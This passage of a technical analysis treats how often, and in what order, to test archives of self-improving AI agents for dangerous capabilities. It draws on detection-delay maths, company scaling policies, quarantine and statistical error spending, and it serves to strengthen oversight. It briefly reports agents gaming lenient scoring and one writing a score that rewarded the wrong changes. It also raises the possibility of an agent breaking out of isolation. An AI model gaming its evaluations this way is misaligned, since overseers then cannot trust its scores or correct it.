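Shorter intervals do not help if they make the tests much worse. Anthropic's first rules for testing its models set a three-month interval. One set of evaluations finished three days late, and Anthropic (2026) says it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed attempts to bring out a model's abilities. It has since replaced that rule too. By the formula, if a rushed round every three months has a 40% chance of detecting the hazard, the mean delay is six months. A round every six months does better if its chance of detection is above 67%. But if the rushed round's chance is already above 67%, even a perfect test every six months would have a longer mean delay.

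For a fixed number of tests, the question is whether to spread them out or save them up. Let λ be the number of hits that the tester can expect per week. If the tests are spread evenly over time, the mean delay is 1/λ. If the tester saves them up and runs a batch every T weeks, each batch has λT expected hits and finds at least one with probability d = 1 − e^(−λT). Substituting this into the formula gives

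T(1/(1 − e^(−λT)) − 1/2) ≈ 1/λ + λT²/12,

where the approximation holds when λT is small. The second term is the extra delay from batching.

With five hazardous agents among 5,000 and ten perfect tests a week on randomly chosen agents, λ = 10 × 5/5,000 = 0.01, and the mean delay is about 100 weeks. Running the tests in one batch every 25 weeks adds only half a week to that delay, while doubling the number of tests would cut it by 50 weeks. The table gives mean delays in weeks for an average of ten tests a week.

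| Hazardous agents among 5,000 | Tests spread evenly | 40 tests every 4 weeks | 250 tests every 25 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100.5 |
| 50 | 10 | 10.1 | 14.7 |
| 500 | 1 | 2.1 | 12.5 |

For rare hazards, then, the number of tests matters far more than their timing. Timing matters when hazards are common, because the first batch of tests will almost certainly find one, so the delay in detecting it is mostly the wait for that batch.

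A mean delay of 100 weeks is four times the length of the search in the running example, and testing for that long would cost $2 million. (If the archive stopped changing and the tester never repeated an agent, the mean would be 83 weeks.) Lowering the sensitivity from 1 to 0.8 raises the mean from 100 weeks to 125.

These figures also assume that testing continues until it finds something. If the budget is only 250 tests, those run before the hazardous agents appear can't find them. If the five hazardous agents all appear in week 20, a tester who runs ten tests a week has only about 50 left and a 5% chance of finding one. A tester who saves all 250 for the end has a 23% chance, but can't find anything before then.

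### A lineage that doubles every week

A hazardous agent can also have descendants that inherit the hazard. Suppose one appears in an archive of 5,000, and its lineage doubles each week by displacing other agents, so that the archive stays the same size. After t weeks there are 2^t hazardous agents, and ten perfect tests a week produce 0.002 × 2^t expected hits per week. Up to week t, the total number of expected hits is

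0.002 × (2^t − 1) / ln 2.

The chance of no hit is e to the power of minus this total, so it falls to 50% when the total reaches ln 2. This happens when 2^t = 1 + (ln 2)²/0.002 ≈ 241, so t ≈ 7.9. The median detection therefore comes after about 8 weeks, when about 240 hazardous agents are present.

Extra tests bring detection forward much less than when the number of hazards is constant. Twenty tests a week would bring the median detection time forward by one week, to when the lineage has about 120 hazardous agents. Bringing it down to four weeks, when there are 16, would take about 160 tests a week, at a cost of $320,000.

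Timing also matters more when a hazard spreads, even if the lineage starts with a single agent. If the tester spreads ten tests over each week, there is about a 5% chance that the lineage is still undetected after ten weeks, when it has about 1,000 members. If the tester instead runs 40 tests every four weeks, that chance is about 18%, because the lineage grows sixteenfold between rounds. When a tester has reason to think that a hazard would spread, small, frequent rounds are safer than large, occasional ones with the same average number of tests per week.

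### When the tests stop just above the threshold

The probability of detection depends on how many agents the tester examines and whether the tests are hard enough for them. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models the second factor for a single AI system that becomes more dangerous over time.

The model measures danger on a single scale, y, and orders the tests by the level of danger each can detect. The system's true level at time t is y_t, and it fails every test above that level. At levels below y_t, the test sensitivity function r(y) gives the rate at which tests reveal that the system can reach level y. This rate is per unit of danger, so it can exceed 1, unlike sensitivity in the earlier calculations.

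The tester's estimate of the danger, ŷ, is the highest level at which the system passes a test. For the estimate to be no higher than some level y, the system must fail every test between y and y_t. The probability of this is

F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t.

If r is a constant k, the chance of missing that the system has crossed a threshold y* is exp(−k(y_t − y*)). If there are many tests above and below the system's level, the estimate trails the true level by about 1/k on average.

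Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5 and a system that gains one unit of danger per time step. They compare a stronger and a weaker testing programme, whose reported results match rates of 2 and 0.5. They then assume the evaluators lack the resources to build harder tests, so both rates fall to 0.1 above level 6. The lag in the table is the average time between crossing the threshold and detection, counting only crossings detected by level 10.

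| Testing programme | Chance of missing the crossing | Lag in time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger, full effort up to level 10 | near zero | 0.5 |
| Stronger, little effort above level 6 | about 10% | just under 0.5 |
| Weaker, full effort up to level 10 | just under 10% | 1.5 |
| Weaker, little effort above level 6 | about 40% | 1.27 |

In the weaker programme, the chance of a miss rises from about 10% to about 41%, or exp(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4), because the system soon outgrows the tests that could have caught it. The average lag falls, but only because it excludes crossings that the tester never detects. A tester who reports the average lag should therefore also report the share of hazards missed.

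Putting all the effort above level 6 also works poorly, because it adds about one time step to the lag and the tester sees little of the rise towards the threshold. Setting the threshold higher, where testing is already thin, raises the chance of a miss above 80% in both programmes. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting each period's budget between tests near the system's estimated level and harder ones. They also warn against starting late, because the tester must then build the same tests in less time and with less information about the trend.

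They measure lag in units of progress and convert it to time by assuming a steady pace. This makes the weakness of calendar triggers hard to see. If the tester can do only a fixed amount of testing each week and the system improves twice as fast, the amount of testing per unit of danger halves. In the weaker programme with full effort, this raises the chance of a miss from 8% to 29%.

#### One scale of danger and no false alarms

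An agent can be good at attacking networks and useless at biology, so a single scale may not describe it. Suppose half of the tests at every level cover network attacks and half cover biology, and the agent crosses the threshold in only one area. Half of the tests are then irrelevant, which again raises the weaker programme's chance of a miss from 8% to 29%. Separate scales would fix this case but would not account for combinations of abilities. Bova and colleagues note that the greatest risks come from agents with several dangerous capabilities, and leave the relationships between scales to future work.

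The model also assumes that a passed test is never a false alarm. False alarms matter more than usual here because the estimate is the highest level passed, so a single one can raise it permanently. In the running example, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce a false flag every ten weeks on average, while finding one of the five hazardous agents takes 100 weeks. Without confirmation tests, the estimate would probably be wrong long before testing found a hazardous agent.

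The formula T(1/d − 1/2) also assumes that repeating a test the system has already failed gives a fresh chance of detection. In the version of the model that Bova and colleagues mostly use, old results persist, and the tester gets a new chance only when the system progresses to a higher level. If a system stops improving at level 5.5 in that version, the weaker programme has a 78% chance of never detecting the crossing. A fresh chance in every round is plausible when an agent succeeds in only some of its runs, but not when every run stops at a token cap that is too low.

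An archive fits the model even less well because its highest level of danger can fall when the search deletes agents or when descendants lose abilities. The tester also has to choose the right agent. If only one agent has crossed the threshold and each agent has a 5% chance of being tested, even the stronger programme detects it only 5% of the time.

Bova and colleagues did not fit the model to real evaluations and say that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. The 10% and 40% figures illustrate how sparse testing above a threshold can undo the benefit of good testing below it, but they are not estimates for any real system.

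### What company rules would require of an archive

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, combines calendar and event triggers. It requires a public risk report every three to six months. The report must include evaluations of all publicly deployed models and of internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. These internal models include, at a minimum, any that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

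Anthropic must produce an analysis between reports if it publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also produce one if an internal model is found to pose significantly greater risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research, and it then has 30 days to publish.

The 25-week search in the running example would fit between two reports six months apart. If reports came every three months, the search would still produce about 13 generations, or 2,600 agents, between them. A report may also describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so it could leave out up to about four more generations.

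The policy doesn't specify how many agents to test. It allows Anthropic to analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers all models except Mythos 5 and a model called Model 2 in a single section. An operator could argue for grouping 5,000 scaffolds around one language model in the same way, but would need evidence that they are similar in dangerous capability, because scaffolds alone made a large difference in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Getting that evidence requires testing a sample.

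The 30-day limit starts when someone finds the hazard, not when the dangerous model appears, so it has no effect on hazards that nobody has found. It is also long for an archive, where a lineage that doubles every week would grow almost twentyfold in 30 days unless the operator stopped it before publishing the analysis.

OpenAI's rules depend more on capability thresholds and stages of development. The current *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that it was still the foundation of the company's approach. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a system that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

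If deployment triggers testing, the cost depends on how much of the archive the operator releases. In the running example, testing three agents before deployment would cost $6,000, while testing all 5,000 before publishing the archive would cost $10 million. The Critical threshold is harder to apply because any agent could cross it at any point in the search. To apply safeguards during development, the operator has to test while the search is still running.

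Rules based on stages also assume that a model moves through the stages as a unit. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. In an archive, one agent may be in use outside the company while its siblings are still producing children. The operator would have to record a stage for each agent and repeat the checks whenever an agent changed stage.

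OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A search that only rewrites scaffolds involves no such run, so the requirement would not apply to it, however capable the agents became.

One of OpenAI's newer rules would be easy to apply to an archive. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company monitors all use of its Astra model with tools. Because the rule depends on the underlying model, it would cover every agent built on Astra, whether there were five or 5,000. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. If the $1.4 million that it might cost to make the agents in the running example were all spent on inference, monitoring would cost about $275,000,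 more than half the testing budget. Monitoring could catch an agent attempting an attack, but not one that has the ability and hasn't used it.

Companies that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describe their methods in a safety and security framework. OpenAI summarizes its framework publicly in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Another such framework, in a document hosted by METR (2025), sets trigger points throughout development and deployment, some for full evaluations and others for "lighter-touch" ones.

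Lighter and fuller evaluations correspond to the screens and full tests of an archive. In the running example, screening each of the 200 new agents for $20 would cost $4,000 a week and leave enough money for eight full tests. This works only if the trigger points refer to the archive as a whole. The same framework would require all 5,000 full tests if every new agent counted as a new model that needed a full evaluation, while a single test might be enough if the archive counted as one model. An operator who adopts any of these rules should therefore state in advance what counts as a model and how many agents the tester must examine at each trigger.

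### Holding agents for review

Some organisations already use events to decide when to stop and look more closely. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can propose changes to its own prompts, tools and working procedures. Software that the agent cannot edit scores each proposal from 0 to 1 on two sets of tasks. It accepts a proposal only if neither score falls by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times that of the current version. It holds any proposal with a gain above 0.3 for human review.

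A very large gain in score can mean an agent has found a way to cheat. Agents in the Infinity Machine exploited lenient scoring four times, usually within one iteration. But a trigger based on large gains is only as reliable as the score. In one run, an agent wrote a score that rewarded changes in the wrong direction, and none of the system's checks caught it. The rule for large gains is also untested, because the one time the system tried to adopt a set of its own lessons, the software rejected the change because of its cost.

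The size of the jump that triggers a full test determines how many false alarms the tester gets. Suppose every agent in the running example has a true success rate of 50% on 60 tasks, so all differences between parents and children are luck. A child would still score at least 10 percentage points above its parent about 16% of the time. With 200 new agents a week, that makes 32 false alarms, and the tester has only ten full tests to investigate them. A threshold of 30 points would produce only about one false alarm every seven weeks, but it would miss most real improvements. Repeating the scoring tasks for agents that pass the lower threshold would remove many of the false alarms with little extra testing.

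OpenAI's response to Astra is an example of an event trigger based on dangerous capability instead of general performance. When early evidence suggested in August 2026 that the model might meet the Critical threshold for cyber attacks, OpenAI extended its monitoring of Astra beyond training and evaluation to all use with tools. After this finding and a security incident involving Hugging Face, it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold. Its monitoring also has a much faster trigger, under which staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest priority is false. An operator could apply the same default to an archive by barring a suspicious agent from becoming a parent until a full test is complete.

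A calendar rule can also hold agents back before any warning appears. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that the wait follows each model that improves AI capability, and that safety work can start earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants legislation to include speed limits on AI that improves itself. According to Business Today, one of his proposals is a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models.

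If a 14-day wait applied to every agent in an archive, no agent could become a parent until two weeks after it appeared. The longest line of descent in the running example would shrink from 25 agents to 13, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would cut it to two or three. A wait that covered only agents that improved on the best score would give less protection, because a hazardous agent with a middling score could become a parent immediately.

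A waiting period leaves time for a long test and slows the spread of an unnoticed hazard, but it does not detect hazardous agents. With ten tests a week, 95% of new agents would finish the wait untested. If the wait lengthened the hazardous lineage's doubling time from one week to two, the median detection would come after about 14 weeks instead of 8, but about 120 hazardous agents would be present at that point instead of 240.

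## Retesting agents whose results are out of date

Evaluators who schedule tests for new agents also have to decide what to do about old results. A clean result shows that one agent, running on one language model, failed one version of the test under one set of conditions. If any of these changes, the agent may be able to do something that it could not do before or that the old test could not detect.

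A change can also undermine conclusions about untested agents. After 150 clean random tests, a tester in the running example can put an upper bound of about 2% on the share of hazardous agents. If the operator then gives every agent a stronger language model, that bound applies only to the archive as it was before the change.

### When a clean result stops being evidence

| Change | Clean results in doubt | Cheapest response |
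|---|---|---|
| The test gains new tasks | All of them, for the new tasks only | Run the new tasks |
| The token limit rises | Those with runs that stopped at the old limit | Repeat those runs with the new limit |
| The threshold falls | Those with scores between the new and old thresholds | Look up the stored scores |
| The operator replaces the language model | All agents that use it | Full tests, on a sample if necessary |
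| The environment changes | Agents that can use the new tool, permission or service | Full tests of those agents |

Some of these changes require no new runs if the tester has kept good records. When the threshold falls from 80 points to 60, the tester can use stored scores to identify the agents that now count as hazardous, and can regrade old logs with a better grader. A higher token limit requires new runs, but only for some agents. A higher limit can matter a great deal, since no model completed AISI's 32-step attack on fewer than 30 million tokens.

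Replacing the language model affects every agent, and old scores predict the effect poorly. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, tuned several scaffolds for Gemini 3.8 Flash, then ran them on the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. Out of 40 coding tasks, the number solved fell from 17 to 12 with one scaffold and rose from 1 to 6 with another. Luck may explain part of these differences, but the stronger model clearly did not improve every scaffold equally. A weaker model isn't necessarily safer either. In *Masked Erosion*, switching to one revealed that spare safeguards had been lost.

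Shah and Kathrotia also warn that outside services change over months of use and that stored scores become outdated when an operator tightens its safety rules. They recommend retesting archived agents whenever those rules change.

### Stored scores that kept unsafe programs in use

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, measured what happens when the rules change partway through a search. (This is not the Darwin Gödel Machine team.) In their experiments, language models repeatedly rewrote small programs that decide whether a requested action is allowed and, if so, carry it out. The tasks covered accessing user sessions, writing files inside an authorised folder, using tools within the limits of an approval, and acting on a simulated user's consent.

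Each test is a stream of requests mixed with other events, such as the withdrawal of a permission. The environment keeps its own record of every action, so a program cannot hide an unauthorised one. A program is unsafe if it takes any unauthorised action. To count as fully correct, it must be safe and complete the allowed work, so a program that refuses every request does not pass.

In the tasks with the rule change, a full permission check uses 12 units, while reading an access token's version number uses one. The models were told to use fewer units without weakening the rules. One way to do this is to store a permission decision and reuse it until the token's version number changes. This was safe under the original rules, and programs that did it passed every test.

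The researchers then made permission also depend on a grant further up a chain of delegation in one version, and on the requested resource's classification in the other. Either the grant or the classification could change while the token's version number stayed the same, so a program could keep acting on a permission that no longer held. The starting program, which checked permission on every request, remained correct.

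The main experiment ran 48 searches. Half used OpenEvolve's controller and database, and half used the Darwin Gödel Machine's functions for choosing parents, updating the archive and computing scores. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 edited the programs. The new dependency appeared after the eighth edit, and until then every program selected for use had passed all the tests. After the twentieth edit, each search split into two branches. One kept the stored scores, while the other retested the archived programs and updated their scores before continuing.

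At edit 60, the branches with stored scores were using an unsafe program in 22 of the 48 histories and a fully correct one in only 7. With refreshed scores, none of the programs was unsafe and all 48 were fully correct. These figures come from the search's own tests, expanded to cover the new dependency. On independent tests, which combined events in new ways and were not used in the search, refreshing the scores cut the number of unsafe programs from 25 to 3 and raised the number of fully correct ones from 6 to 43.

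Each of the 22 archives with unsafe selections also held a correct program. In one history, a program from the third edit had a stored score of 0.108, although it scored zero on the current tests. The search still ranked this program first at edit 100, even though the archive already held correct programs from edits 9 and 13. After the scores were refreshed, the search selected the program from edit 13 before the model had written any new code.

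Refreshing can only correct failures that the current tests detect. One of the three programs that remained unsafe stored a separate decision for each request but one version number for all of them. Checking request A updated the number, which made an old decision about request B look current. The search's tests never combined requests in this way.

The experiment provides direct evidence about archives with out-of-date results, but its archives were small and held programs for narrow tasks, and its tests measured unauthorised actions rather than dangerous capabilities. It suggests that stored results in an archive of agents can mislead a search for a long time after a rule change, but does not show how often this happens.

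### Checks that left a failed program running

An operator might retest only the programs that the search is about to modify (the parents), assuming that safe parents will have safe children. Zhang and colleagues tried this in a separate set of 72 histories, choosing independently whether to apply the current tests to parents and to the program in use. The last two columns count selections, out of 432 over six generations.

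| Tests for parents | Tests for the program in use | Histories that ended unsafe | Unsafe parents | Unsafe programs in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 22 | 47 | 132 |
| Current | Old | 22 | 0 | 132 |
| Old | Current | 0 | 46 | 0 |
| Current | Current | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Testing the parents removed every unsafe parent but did not change which program was running. The parent only determines where the next edit starts. A separate rule selects the program to run, and that rule was still based on old scores. In 123 of the 132 unsafe cases, the rule failed to select an available new program that passed the current tests.

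Testing everything can also fail if the operator has no plan for when nothing passes. Another experiment tested the current program and two proposed replacements in each generation. One common rule kept the current program if all three failed. GPT and Sonnet each tried to repair the same 42 failed programs, and all three candidates failed in 6 cases for GPT and 8 for Sonnet. In all 14 cases, keeping the current program left an unsafe one running, while returning to the original program, which was still correct, restored safety.

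Such failures persisted in longer runs. In 198 branches, the full tests rejected the program in use as unsafe 346 times, and each time the search kept running exactly the same code. All but one of these cases came from histories edited by Qwen3 Coder. A weak editor makes this problem much worse because a failed program stays in use until the editor produces one that passes.

The fallback must also pass the current tests. For each of the 72 histories, Zhang and colleagues took the program that had most recently passed the old tests. Under the new rules, 20 of these programs were unsafe and another 15 failed in other ways, so an operator who relied on the last approved version would have had a working program in only about half of the histories.

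### A retesting order for 5,000 agents

Suppose the archive in the running example has reached 5,000 agents when the operator replaces the language model that all of them use. The tester has 100 of the 250 full tests left. Testing every agent on the new model would cost $10 million, fifty times the remaining $200,000. The figures below assume a sensitivity of 0.8 and independent errors.

The tester retests the agents in use first because they can do harm immediately. If there are ten, the budget allows two tests of each, which leaves a 4% chance of missing a hazardous one.

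The agents most likely to become parents are the next priority, and the tester can identify them from the search's selection weights. If the 40 most likely parents would produce half of the next 200 agents, testing them covers the parents of about 100 new agents, compared with only one or two for 40 agents chosen at random.

The last 40 tests go to a random sample of the other 4,950 agents in the archive, and only these tests provide information about that group.

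| Group | Agents in group | Tests | Cost | If every test is clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 10 | 20 | $40,000 | Each agent, if hazardous, had a 4% chance of passing |
| Likely parents | 40 | 40 | $80,000 | Each agent, if hazardous, had a 20% chance of passing |
| The rest | 4,950 | 40 | $80,000 | At most about 450 are hazardous (95% confidence) |

A limit of 450 is very weak, so the plan mainly protects against harm from agents the operator already uses or builds on. The order of testing should also depend on what changed. If the operator had given 300 agents a new network tool instead of replacing the model, the tests should go to those 300, starting with any in use, because the change does not affect the others.

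### What quarantine would cost the search

Quarantine is a stricter rule under which an agent cannot run or reproduce until it has a current clean result. It has to cover untested agents too, because a rule that applied only to expired results would hold back the 150 agents that the tester had examined and let the other 4,850 run and reproduce.

Suppose one of the 4,950 agents outside the first two groups is hazardous. Under the retesting order, there is a 0.6% chance that the random sample includes it and the test flags it. Otherwise, it can still run and have descendants. Under quarantine with the same 100 tests, it can run and have descendants only if the sample includes it and the test misses it, and the chance of that is less than 0.2%. Quarantine protects against untested agents without anyone having to identify the hazardous ones, although it can't stop someone from stealing a copy.

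At ten tests a week, testing every agent in the archive would take almost ten years. After the first week, the search could build on at most ten agents, and it could not build on their children until someone tested those too. Losing most of the possible parents would probably slow progress, as it did when the Darwin Gödel Machine could build only on its top scorer.

Pausing delayed work much less in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. In 24 histories, they introduced a rule that made every existing program fail, including the original one. The editing model produced a correct program within one generation in 23 histories and within two in the other. A policy of stopping whenever nothing passed would have halted work for only one generation in one history. In the earlier set of 72 histories, applying the current tests to the program in use raised the number of test runs per history by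 23%, but those tests were automatic and required far fewer resources than a full test of an agent.

Zhao and colleagues use a mild form of quarantine for performance scores. When the tasks change, their system rescores archived versions before building on them and counts the tokens this takes as part of the search. Even in runs where the tasks stayed the same, the archive raised token use from 0.82 million to 0.95 million per round. With total token use held equal, the archive's advantage over an otherwise identical search without one fell from 0.10 to 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Rescoring after a task change would use additional tokens.

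A compromise is to let quarantined agents reproduce but keep them out of use. The third row of the table on parent checks somewhat supports this, because no history ended with an unsafe program in use even when some parents were unsafe. However, a separate language model edited the programs in that experiment, so the parent was only code for it to revise. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the parent writes the change itself, so the operator would have to run a quarantined agent to get a child from it. Running it in an isolated environment would reduce the danger, but the agent might break out.

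### False alarms over repeated rounds

Each retest is another chance for a false alarm. If a test wrongly flags 1% of safe agents and its errors are independent, a safe agent tested 20 times has a

1 − 0.99^20 = 18%

chance of at least one flag. An operator who deleted every agent after its first flag would gradually lose many of the safe agents that it tested most often, which are usually the most useful ones.

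Error spending limits this risk by setting a total allowance for false alarms and giving each round a smaller share of it. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use it to decide when a system may adopt a change to itself. With a total allowance of δ, round k gets

α_k = δ / (k(k + 1)).

If δ is 5%, the first round gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the twentieth 0.012%. The shares add up to no more than 5%, however many rounds there are, because 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and the middle terms cancel when the shares are summed.

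Within a round, the tester may want to repeat a test until the answer is clear, but this would invalidate an ordinary statistical test. Wu and colleagues use an anytime-valid test instead, whose error limit holds no matter when the tester stops. To apply the same idea to hazards, the tester starts each round with an evidence score of 1, multiplies it by 50 after each flag and by 0.505 after each clean test, and declares the agent hazardous if the score reaches 1/α_k.

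Each multiplier is the probability of the result at a flag rate of 50% divided by its probability at the false-alarm rate of 1%, which gives 0.5/0.01 = 50 for a flag and 0.5/0.99 = 0.505 for no flag. A safe agent's score stays the same on average, because 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 0.505 = 1. By Ville's inequality, a score that starts at 1 and does not rise on average has a probability of at most α_k of ever reaching 1/α_k.

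In the first round, the score must reach 40, so one immediate flag is enough. The second round requires 120, which takes two flags in a row, and from the eleventh round on it takes three. If the tester ends each round at the first clean test, a safe agent has about a 1.1% chance of being falsely declared dangerous over 20 rounds, instead of 18%. The budget can cover the extra tests because only flagged agents need them.

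Stricter rounds are also more likely to miss a hazardous agent. With a sensitivity of 0.8, the test flags such an agent twice in a row 64% of the time and three times in a row 51% of the time. The tester can catch more hazardous agents by continuing to test after a mixed result, which the method allows. A single flag should still be enough to suspend an agent while the tester investigates, with the stricter standard reserved for decisions such as deleting the agent's whole lineage.

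The guarantee holds only if the chance of a false flag is at most 1% in every test, whatever happened in earlier ones. A leftover solution file breaks this condition, because an agent that finds it will pass every time. Evidence from before a change should not carry over. Wu and colleagues note that approval under an old evaluation rule does not authorise a new one, so the score should restart from 1 in each round. Otherwise, 20 old clean tests would lower the score so much that an agent which had since become hazardous would need five flags in a row.

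Repeated rounds can also clear a hazardous agent by mistake. If an operator may retest a quarantined agent until it passes, and each test has a sensitivity of 0.8, a hazardous agent has an 89% chance of passing within ten tests. The tester can also use error spending here, keeping the total chance of wrongly clearing the agent below 5% by requiring three clean tests in a row on the first and second attempts and four on the third.

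*PACE* (2026) notes that when a self-improving system compares many proposed changes on the same small test set, it keeps accepting changes that only fit the test set's noise. A dangerous-capability test has the same weakness if its results influence which agents are kept, so retests should include some tasks that the search has not used.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a system that gives each successive proposed change a smaller share of a fixed error allowance. This control is strict enough that the system may accept no changes at all. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, instead limit the expected share of accepted changes that make performance unacceptably worse, and require stronger evidence when tasks are reused. Across three benchmarks and two models, an average of 2.78% of the changes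 their method accepted were harmful, compared with 45.59% when the system accepted every apparent improvement.

Limiting the share of errors makes sense for false alarms, since a tester may accept that one flagged agent in ten turns out to be safe. It is a poor standard for clearing agents, because releasing many safe agents does not make up for releasing one that can carry out a serious attack.

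### How many examples re-scoring needs

An operator who refreshes an archive's scores must also decide how many examples to use for each agent. With too few, an agent that gets lucky may displace a better one. Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026), in *SPLICE*, prove a bound for this problem in a system that searches for better prompts. If the search re-scores M candidates on n new examples each and keeps the highest scorers, the true score of the best candidate it holds falls by more than ε with a probability of at most δ, provided that

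n ≥ (c/ε²) ln(M/δ).

Scores run from 0 to 1, and c is 1 if each candidate gets its own examples and 2 if all candidates share the same ones. The logarithm appears because the chance that any given worse candidate outscores the best one shrinks exponentially as n grows. Adding up these chances multiplies the total by M, but a modest increase in n cancels that.

For 16 candidates, with ε = 0.2, δ = 0.05 and c = 1, the formula gives 145 examples each. For the 5,000 agents in the running example, it gives 288 each, about twice as many for an archive about 300 times as large. The total still rises from 2,320 examples to 1.44 million, which would cost about $2.6 million at $1.84 per attempt, the average that Kapoor and colleagues measured. Halving ε for more precision quadruples the number of examples.

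Most of SPLICE's own batches have fewer than 145 examples, so Acharya and colleagues score each candidate once and store the result. The best stored score therefore never falls, which helps while the tasks stay the same. It becomes a weakness after a rule change, as in the archives where an old score kept a failing program in first place.

The theorem concerns average performance, so it can't show that an agent is safe. An agent that completes a dangerous task in one run out of 1,000 has about a 75% chance of never completing it in 288 runs. Re-scoring can restore a sensible ranking for the search, but the tester still needs separate full tests for danger.
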